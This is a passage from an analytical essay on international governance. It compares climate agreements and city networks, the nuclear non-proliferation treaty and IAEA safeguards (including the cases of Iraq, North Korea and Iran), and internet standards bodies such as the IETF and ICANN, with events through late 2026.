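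The annual conferences have struggled too. COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, was the longest UN climate conference ever. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries complained instead about money, including the lack of a decision on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and European negotiators would probably dispute their account. They also report that governments could not agree on guidance for what future pledges should contain.

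Unlike the ozone treaty's members, those of the climate convention never adopted voting rules, so a few determined governments can block a decision.

Outside the formal talks, about 80 governments signed up to a global target of getting 35 percent of final energy use from electricity by 2035. Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, takes this and similar initiatives on oceans and mountains as evidence that practical work continues when negotiations fail. That may be right, but signing a shared target is easy, and similar promises by cities and companies have a mixed record.

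### What cities and companies achieved

At Paris, governments also formally welcomed action by cities, regions, companies and investors. The convention's secretariat keeps a public register of their commitments, which listed more than 12,500 of these organisations by January 2018. Many belong to transnational initiatives such as C40, which connects large cities, and the EU's Covenant of Mayors, which asks local authorities to commit to shared energy and climate goals. National pledges fell well short of what the Paris goals required, and supporters hoped these initiatives would fill the gap.

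Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2017), in *Transnational Climate Governance Initiatives*, checked whether 109 of them had the design to do so. They looked for four features:

- a target for cutting emissions;
- an incentive to cut them;
- a baseline, meaning a defined level against which to measure cuts;
- a procedure for monitoring, reporting and verifying results.

These are modest requirements. A company without a baseline can claim credit for a reduction that would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell whether an unverified reduction happened at all. About half of the initiatives had none of the four features, and fewer than 15 percent had three or more. Many existed mainly so that members could meet and exchange ideas, which can be useful but should not count toward closing a gap of billions of tonnes.

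*Cities to the rescue?* (2017) examined thirteen city networks to see whether they could substitute for ambitious action by national governments. Only a minority had committed to quantified emissions cuts, and those commitments were no more ambitious than those of national governments. Provisions for monitoring were limited. Membership was concentrated in Europe and North America, while most of the growth in emissions was elsewhere.

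Both studies measured the design of initiatives. Delivery would be better evidence, since a well-designed initiative may still deliver nothing and a loose one may help a city do something worthwhile, but it is very hard to measure. Suppose a city promises to cut its emissions by 20 percent and does so. If the national government closed coal plants in those years, the city's electricity became cleaner regardless of what the city did. The same reduction also counts toward the national pledge, so adding the city's cut to the national one counts it twice. Early assessments of how much the initiatives could add to national pledges had very mixed results. Some researchers worry that the initiatives could do harm by giving governments an excuse to attempt less.

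### Why national governments still matter

Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema (2024), in *Polycentric Climate Governance*, reviewed what researchers had learned since the Paris Agreement about polycentric efforts to cut emissions. Their database search found 86 articles. They excluded articles that were purely theoretical, did not deal with polycentric governance in depth, or did not deal with cutting emissions, and coded the remaining 28.

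None of the 28 studies analysed the global scale. Seven looked at single countries, six at transnational arrangements and five at groups of countries, and most of the national and local studies were about Europe. The great majority relied on interviews, documents and observation in one or a few places. This provides good evidence about how particular arrangements work, but almost none about whether all of them together reduce the world's emissions, which matters most in an aggregate-effort problem. Kellner and colleagues searched for the word "polycentric" and its variants, and they acknowledge that research under other labels, such as multilevel governance, might add relevant evidence. Even so, this is little evidence for a theory that had been prominent in climate policy for over a decade.

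The clearest finding, repeated across the studies in the review, is that national governments are central to polycentric governance, although scholars often contrast it with state action. National governments set the targets, paid for local projects, coordinated otherwise separate authorities, and punished non-compliance. Results were worse where they failed to act. Tuhkanen and Vulturius (2022), one of the studies in the review, found that missing government policy could lead to greenwashing, in which companies advertise green credentials without changing much. Furumo and Lambin (2021), who studied deforestation, thought companies could partly take over the state's role by regulating themselves, but only where central government had some minimum capacity.

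The review also includes evidence for Ostrom's view. Local projects spread when people shared practical knowledge, and networks such as the Covenant of Mayors helped local authorities learn and monitor one another. Sovacool and Martiskainen (2020) concluded that national policy may speed up an energy transition and polycentric governance can deepen it. The findings count less against Ostrom's own view than against the hope of some of her followers that cities and companies could make up for an unwilling national government.

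### Who has power in a polycentric system

When independent centres adjust to one another, who adjusts to whom matters a great deal. Morrison and colleagues (2019), whose work Kellner and colleagues use in their review, argue that writers on polycentric governance have largely ignored this. They distinguish the power to design the rules, the power to decide how far to implement them (which they call pragmatic power), and the power to frame an issue by deciding what counts as the problem and which solutions deserve discussion.

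The Great Barrier Reef in Australia is the best-studied example. Many bodies formally shared responsibility for protecting it, but some of those in charge avoided applying the relevant laws, while industry, politicians and parts of the media portrayed the rules as an obstacle to economic development. Dividing responsibility among many bodies did not prevent this, and it may have given opponents more places to obstruct protection.

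Networks can have their own hierarchies. C40 works with philanthropic foundations and international campaign groups that favour technical and market-based solutions. Cities that need a foundation's money have a reason to adopt its priorities. According to Leal and Paterson (2024), also in the review, working with these groups limits how far member cities can devise their own strategies.

The same imbalance exists between rich and poor countries. Kaiser (2022) found that the headquarters of transnational climate initiatives were mainly in North America and Europe, and that this had hardly changed as their number grew. He called the system "institutionally polycentric but spatially centralized". This concentration and the skewed membership of the city networks seriously weaken the claim that polycentric governance fits rules to local conditions. Many of the places with the fastest-growing cities,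 and the most to lose from floods and heat, have had little part in writing the rules.

Critics are right about this, but that is not a reason to prefer treaties. American domestic politics strongly shaped both Kyoto and Paris, and poor countries left Antalya without the money they wanted. They at least had a veto there, which they do not have in a network run from New York or Brussels.

### The record in 2026

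The latest UNEP report, published in October 2026, puts global emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent a year since 2016, but UNEP considers it too soon to tell whether emissions have peaked. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion, according to the report's executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

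UNEP says that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C, the more ambitious of the two limits agreed in Paris. At best, it expects warming to peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, which would also mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by methods that nobody has yet used on that scale. The summary compares the cuts this would take with those that countries have pledged, all relative to 2025:

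| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, if countries meet them in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Even if every government met its climate pledges, the world would achieve at most a third of the emissions cuts needed by 2035 for the 1.5°C path, and a little over half of those needed to stay below 2°C. UNEP projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries meet their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies.

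### The American withdrawal

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It withdrew under the first Trump administration in November 2020 and rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. The second withdrawal required only a letter and a year's wait. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, as the United Nations recorded in *United States of America* (2025).

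Later in 2025 the United States sent no delegation to COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil, Scientific American reported. In February 2026 it gave notice that it would leave the 1992 convention, effective 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). It was the first country to announce such a step, Carbon Brief's *Q&A* noted. This may prove the more lasting decision, because only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether that would take a new Senate vote.

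American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). UNEP attributed the rise to growing demand for electricity and a recovery in coal power. Anne Olhoff, the UNEP report's lead author, expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C to global temperatures by the end of the century. Little of the 2025 rise can be due to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which had not yet taken effect. The agreement also does not penalise members for burning more coal.

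The episode also shows how much cities and states can do when a national government turns against climate policy. California had committed to the Paris goals independently of Washington, and Kellner and colleagues cite its vehicle standards as an example of local policy filling a federal gap. Such efforts may well have limited the rise in American emissions, but they were not enough to stop it.

So far, there is little sign that the departure of the second-largest emitter has discouraged other countries, although we would expect it to if cooperation depends on believing that others are doing their part. UNEP found that every other major economy either cut its fossil-fuel emissions in 2025 or slowed their growth, and by October 2026 around two-thirds of all countries had submitted new pledges. This mildly supports Ostrom's theory, but we would also expect it if those governments were mostly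 acting for their own reasons, such as cheap solar power.

### Cheaper technology and the fair comparison

UNEP reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts made at the time of the Paris Agreement, and that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected. It also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. The effects of renewables and policies are difficult to separate because each helped cause the other. *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections*, from the German climate research institute PIK, credits them jointly with preventing faster growth in emissions in 2024.

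Solar panel prices fell by about four-fifths between 2009 and 2015, before the Paris Agreement existed. Much of that fall came from a German law that guaranteed high prices to anyone who sold solar power to the grid, and from Chinese factories that expanded with government support to meet the demand. The institutions behind these policies were national, and China's motives were largely industrial. As in the ten-country example, the lower cost gave each country its own reason to act. Neither the UN treaties nor the city networks deserve most of the credit, although Kyoto gave European governments a reason to subsidise renewables.

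Ostrom's defenders have a good reply to the gloomy figures: Paris and the networks around it should be compared with no agreement at all, rather than with an ideal treaty that binds every country, which governments sought for twenty years and could not get. The record looks better by that comparison, since UNEP's earlier projection was 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, and the projection under current policies is now 2.8°C. UNEP says Paris played a key role in lowering the projections and spurring renewable energy, as Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reported.

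Comparing projected warming before and after Paris is the right test, but the result is unclear because sources disagree on the baseline. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn puts the course before Paris at around 4°C, which would make the improvement about 1.2°C rather than 0.2 to 0.7°C. Some of the improvement would have happened without Paris, because solar panels were already getting cheaper. UNEP is also a UN body, so it is not the most detached judge of a UN agreement. Paris probably helped somewhat by giving governments a common timetable and giving investors a sense of where policy was heading. The weak pledges of 2025 suggest that peer pressure did little beyond that.

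Governments also had options short of an ideal treaty. Within a year of Paris, they agreed to binding limits on one group of greenhouse gases in the Kigali Amendment. Another option is to charge for the carbon in imports, as the EU now does through its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Importers of steel, cement and a few other goods pay for the carbon emitted in making them, less any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. This gives exporting countries a reason to price carbon themselves. It is the nearest thing in climate policy to the ozone treaty's trade ban, although that treaty also had a fund for poorer countries. The EU wrote the rule alone, and many developing countries objected to it at Antalya.

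## Nuclear safeguards and the suppliers' group

The spread of nuclear weapons is closer to a weakest-link problem than to an aggregate-effort problem like climate change, where each new coal plant adds a little to the total. A single new nuclear-armed state can change the security of a whole region, and its neighbours may decide that they need weapons too. Unlike in many weakest-link problems, the country that undermines the shared effort usually does so deliberately. Most governments would rather go without nuclear weapons as long as their rivals do the same, so each needs a way to check on the others.

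Governments have dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), an inspectorate called the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is also the model for several proposals to control AI.

### The bargain

The first plan, the Baruch Plan, went much further. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control the raw materials and run every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the NPT became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of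 nuclear weapons.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have a nuclear bomb by the 1970s, and by 1964 five had tested one. Under the NPT, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

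The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties by the UN's count. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

These terms are plainly unequal, but a country without weapons gains its neighbours' restraint, which it cannot get alone. The promise of peaceful technology is harder to defend. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, and the treaty does not forbid enrichment. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. The technology offered to persuade countries to join may therefore bring some of them closer to a bomb.

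### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a government declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of the facilities that hold it. The agency divides these into zones, and the operator of each records everything that enters or leaves. About once a year the operator measures what is there, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

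material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60. It should hold 90. If the operator finds 88, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. That does not prove theft, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether ordinary error could explain the gap. They also weigh items, take samples for the agency's laboratories, and leave seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

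Two published standards determine how much effort safeguards take. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The timeliness goal is how soon the agency aims to detect a diversion, based on how long the country would need to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
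|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Critics think the quantities are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and Cochran and Paine (1995), writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that skilled designers could use far less. Measurement error is also a problem at large plants. A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel may handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so an error of 1 percent leaves an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone cannot rule out a diversion at such a plant, so the agency also relies heavily on cameras and continuous monitoring.

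When inspectors find a breach, the director general reports it to the agency's 35-nation board, which can refer the country to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw technical help, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. The Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are also the five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

### The exporters' club

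In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the NPT, so it had not broken it. Even with the treaty in place, if one exporter refused a risky sale, another could take the business.

Seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year and published common guidelines in 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group that grew out of these meetings now has 48 members. It has no treaty or permanent secretariat and decides by consensus. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export laws. One list covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and fuel. A second, added in 1992, covers dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. When a member refuses a sale of dual-use goods, it tells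 the others so that they don't undercut the refusal.

The suppliers' group was able to include France, a major exporter that stayed outside the NPT until 1992. In the 1970s France had agreed to sell plants for extracting plutonium to South Korea and Pakistan. Both sales collapsed, mainly because of American pressure. Common rules made it easier for exporters to refuse such deals without losing the business to one another. The group could also add goods to its lists without asking nearly two hundred governments to ratify an amendment.

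However, the suppliers had no right to inspect anyone. They depended on IAEA inspections under the treaty to learn whether a buyer was keeping its promises. Since 1992 they have generally required buyers that the treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states to place all their nuclear activities under safeguards. This has given countries a commercial reason to accept inspection, just as the ozone treaty's trade rules gave them a reason to phase out CFCs.

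In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the suppliers' group exempted India from this rule, although India had nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT. Supporters hoped to bring India's civilian reactors under safeguards, and some are now covered. But the exemption gave India much of the benefit that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to obtain. Hatz also records a broader complaint that a club of advanced states divides the world into countries that have a technology and countries that must ask for it.

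### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared research reactors and found all the fuel in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at the same site as the reactors. The agency had checked only the material that Iraq declared. Western companies had supplied many of the programme's machine tools, which is why the suppliers' group added its dual-use list in 1992.

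The IAEA did not fix the weakness in inspections until 1997, when its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A country that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacture and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations to resolve doubts, and can take swabs there to detect uranium enrichment, which leaves traces that are very hard to clean away. The protocol changes the inspectors' task from checking a country's records to checking whether those records are complete.

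The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 countries apply it, but some of those that cause the most concern do not. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* describes a planned agreement under which Saudi Arabia would accept inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. The inspections would therefore not cover a secret programme elsewhere, which is the problem the protocol was meant to solve. The agreement would also not bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the inspection terms "very satisfactory". He is also running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him.

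### North Korea and the Khan network

The agency's first inspections in North Korea, in 1992, were more effective than its inspections in Iraq had been. Laboratory analysis of samples showed that North Korea had extracted plutonium on more occasions than it had admitted. When the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal that June, and a deal with the United States the next year froze its plutonium production in exchange for oil and the promise of new reactors. The deal broke down in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and North Korea left the treaty in January 2003.

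The IAEA had done its job by detecting a false declaration, but governments could not agree on how to respond. China, North Korea's neighbour and main trading partner, opposed strong measures, and the Security Council imposed no broad sanctions until the country tested a bomb in October 2006. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors in 2009, and the agency now watches the country mainly by satellite. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi reported in November 2026 that North Korea had extended its enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

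The suppliers' group failed to stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, from selling nuclear technology abroad. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. From the late 1980s he sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen in several countries. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts for Libya. Pakistan and Malaysia were both outside the group, and some of his suppliers in member countries evaded export controls by disguising what they sold or where it was going.

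American and British intelligence agencies, not IAEA inspectors, exposed the A. Q. Khan network. In October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. The Security Council responded in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have export controls and outlaw trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The suppliers' group needed a rule that also bound non-members, and only the Council could make one quickly.

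### Iran

Iran, an NPT member since 1970, hid an enrichment programme until an exile group revealed it in 2002. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in 2006, and UN sanctions followed. Under a 2015 agreement with major powers, Iran limited its enrichment and applied the Additional Protocol in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. It then enriched uranium to 60 percent, a short step from the roughly 90 percent generally used in weapons.

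On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined later that month. According to a confidential agency report cited in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

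The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be working and ended the inspectors' access to them. Before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, which fits Grossi's estimate of up to ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to verify it for seventeen months. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

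Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reports its ambassador's argument that holding Iran responsible for the disruption blamed the victim. The fear of attack is reasonable, since the United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026, and knowing where the uranium is would help anyone planning another raid. But that fear does not explain why Iran enriched uranium so far beyond what its power station needs. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi calls access Iran's legal obligation.

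Iran has not left the treaty. In late November the chairman of its parliament's national security committee said that members would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided on one, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported. So far the case is evidence of the limits of both inspection and force. Years of inspections showed how much enriched uranium Iran had but did not stop it from making more. The attacks wrecked the enrichment plants, and nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where the uranium is.

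### The disarmament half of the bargain

The NPT's members meet every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe the main obstacle as a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over a nuclear plant it occupied in Ukraine, and the United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

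Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers did work together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the draft lost earlier language on no first use, a halt to producing bomb material and a successor to the last US–Russian arms treaty. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the nuclear powers' resistance to such commitments and the Iran war for the conference's failure to reach consensus.

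The conference's president may have overstated the matter in calling a third failure "disastrous", since the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty's obligations do not depend on one. The greater danger is that countries without nuclear weapons will conclude that the nuclear-armed states have stopped keeping their part of the bargain.

The world's nuclear stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000, mostly because of decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow. The last of those agreements, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia stopped taking part in its inspections and data exchanges in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Associated Press (2026) noted that this left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than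 half a century.

Russia had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington did not formally reply, and in February Russia's foreign minister said his country would observe the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). American officials wanted a broader agreement covering Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China answered that the two larger powers should make cuts first.

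On 19 November the presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. In a small sign of movement, President Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual condition that the others make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks, as Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observed. Any restraint by Russia and the United States still depends on each side's estimate of what the other is doing, without inspectors to confirm it.

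### How much did the treaty achieve?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. This does not show that the treaty worked, because his forecast may have been wrong and most members probably never wanted a bomb. Simply comparing members with non-members would also be misleading, because the countries most determined to build weapons had good reason not to join.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to account for how inclined each country was to join the NPT in the first place, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence in the NPT's favour. The size of the effect remains uncertain, because only a couple of dozen countries have ever seriously considered a bomb and a government's private wish for one is difficult to measure.

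Other studies emphasise security and alliances. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that, from 1945 to 2000, proliferation was more likely where a country faced serious threats, had no guarantee of protection from a great power and was less integrated into the world economy. Alliances also gave the protector a way to apply pressure. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions partly because the United States threatened to abandon it. Washington used similar pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s.

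Economic sanctions seem to have worked best when the threat alone was enough. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, points out that sanctions look ineffective if one counts only the countries that were sanctioned, because those countries had already decided to accept the risk. After American laws made sanctions more predictable in the 1970s, countries that depended heavily on the United States largely avoided starting weapons programmes, and the countries that did start them tended to have less to lose from sanctions.

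Difficulty and cost matter too. Hymans (2012) calculated in *Botching the Bomb* that successful programmes launched before 1970 took about seven years, while those launched later took about seventeen, and most of the later programmes failed. He mainly blames bad management by governments that interfered with their scientists. Export controls may also have contributed by forcing buyers to use smugglers and make parts themselves, but the two explanations are hard to separate.

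The effects of the treaty and of great-power pressure are even harder to separate. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, treat the NPT as an agreement between the two superpowers to restrain their own allies and clients. On this view, superpower pressure accounted for most of the restraint. Even so, the treaty gave the superpowers a common rule to enforce, and inspections gave them evidence they could show others. Governments also found it easier to sign a treaty that their rivals were signing than to be seen giving in to Washington or Moscow.

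The NPT most likely had a real but secondary effect, which was greatest when a powerful country was willing to back it. The United States pressed South Korea hard, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975. It went easier on Pakistan in the 1980s, when it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and Pakistan completed its bomb. Saudi Arabia may be the next test. It is a member of the treaty, but its crown prince has said it will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

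## Internet standards and domain names

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks. They can carry one another's traffic because they follow the same technical rules, and a web address leads to the same site from Lima or Lagos because they use the same directory. Agreeing on common rules and a common directory is a coordination problem, so it should suit voluntary, multi-stakeholder bodies. Engineers, companies and user groups do run most of this system, and governments mainly advise.

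### How engineers agree on a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes most of the internet's core protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data. Anyone can join its mailing lists, post a proposal (an "Internet-Draft") or criticise someone else's. If a draft attracts enough interest, a working group revises it in public, often for years. The group then invites comments from the whole IETF, and a committee of senior engineers reviews the result before publication.

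The IETF does not vote, partly because it has no members and so no way to determine who could vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the chair of a working group should look for objections rather than support. To find the serious problems, the chair should ask whether anyone cannot live with an option, because asking whether everyone is happy with it invites complaints about taste. The group must consider each serious objection. If it decides that the drawbacks of fixing the problem are too great, the chair can declare "rough consensus" even though the objector still disagrees, and the objector can appeal.

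At meetings, chairs sometimes ask each side to hum, which gives a sense of opinion without a count. Resnick thinks a hum should start a discussion rather than end one. He argues that five people who have found a real flaw can hold up a hundred who have no answer to it, and that a company gains nothing by sending more employees to agree with it. This approach gives chairs a lot of discretion. Resnick was also partly describing an ideal, since he wrote the document in response to what he saw as a slide toward majority voting in working groups.

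Engineers also want "running code", meaning software that works. A protocol can become a proposed standard without any, but to reach the highest level it needs wide use and at least two independent implementations that work together. The IETF cannot make anyone adopt a standard, and companies ignore many of them.

### How ICANN makes policy on names

Domain names need more central control than protocols do. The root zone, a small file at the top of the system, lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .fr, and the servers that hold its records. If networks used two rival root zones, the same address could lead to two different sites. Whoever edits the root zone therefore decides, in practice, which top-level domains exist. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, has had this job since 1998.

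Policy starts in three supporting organisations, one each for generic domains such as .com, country domains such as .fr, and numerical addresses. The one for generic domains has a council that includes registries (companies that run top-level domains), registrars (companies that sell names to the public), other businesses and non-commercial users. Working groups draft a policy, the council votes on it, and ICANN's board decides. Governments sit on an advisory committee and have no vote on the board, but the board must consider their advice. It can reject the committee's consensus advice only if at least 60 percent of directors vote to do so.

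ICANN enforces its policies through contracts. A registry needs a contract with ICANN to run a generic domain, and a registrar needs one to sell names in it directly. A company that breaks the rules can lose its contract and can then no longer do that business. This makes ICANN something like a club that can impose a strong penalty, which the IETF cannot do. ICANN has much less power over country domains, whose registries mostly set their own policies.

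The dispute over .amazon shows how much influence governments have at ICANN. Amazon applied for the domain in 2012, and Brazil and Peru objected. The government committee advised against it, and the board rejected the application in 2014. Amazon appealed to an independent panel, which found in 2017 that the board had followed the governments' advice without examining their reasons itself. ICANN later approved the domain.

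### American oversight and the Dubai conference

Until 2016, ICANN maintained the root zone, gave blocks of addresses to regional registries and kept the lists of numbers that protocols use under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. These tasks are known as the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The department also authorised each change to the root zone. The contract arguably gave the United States more influence over ICANN than any other government had, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*. In 2005, for example, the department asked ICANN to delay a planned .xxx domain for pornography after thousands of Americans complained. ICANN did not approve the domain until 2011.

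Some governments wanted to move more of this authority to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which only states can vote. In December 2012, 151 countries met in Dubai to revise the ITU's 1988 treaty on international telephone traffic. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment maker Cisco, point out that money was also at stake. Under the old system, the country where a call began paid the country where it ended, usually well above cost. Poorer countries earned foreign currency this way because rich countries made more of the calls, but internet calling was reducing that income.

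During the conference, Russia, China and several Arab states announced a text that would give governments the right to manage internet names and addresses. The United States, Britain and their allies kept the internet out of the treaty, but Russia proposed a non-binding resolution that encouraged the ITU to play a larger part in internet policy. Ermert (2012) reported in *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution* that at about 1:30 in the morning the chair asked for a "sense of the room", counted raised name plates and declared the resolution adopted. New Zealand asked the conference to record that it had voted against. According to the ITU transcript, the chair replied that it "was not a vote". He had used an informal show of opinion to end the argument, which chairs at the IETF do not do.

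The formal vote that evening was on a provision giving states a right of access to telecommunications services. Sudan and Cuba, both under American sanctions, had inspired the provision. It passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions, according to EDRi's *WCIT*. The American delegation announced that it would not sign the treaty. Eighty-nine countries signed, and 55, including Japan and most of Europe, did not.

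Inside Global Tech's *New ITU Regulations Face En Masse Rejection* (2012) reported that the American ambassador said internet policy should be set by "citizens, communities, and broader society" rather than by states. This principle suited the United States government, which still held the contract for the root zone, but it does not fully explain the split. Pepper and Sharp believe that many countries might have signed if there had been no late vote on access, which gave delegates no time to consult their governments.

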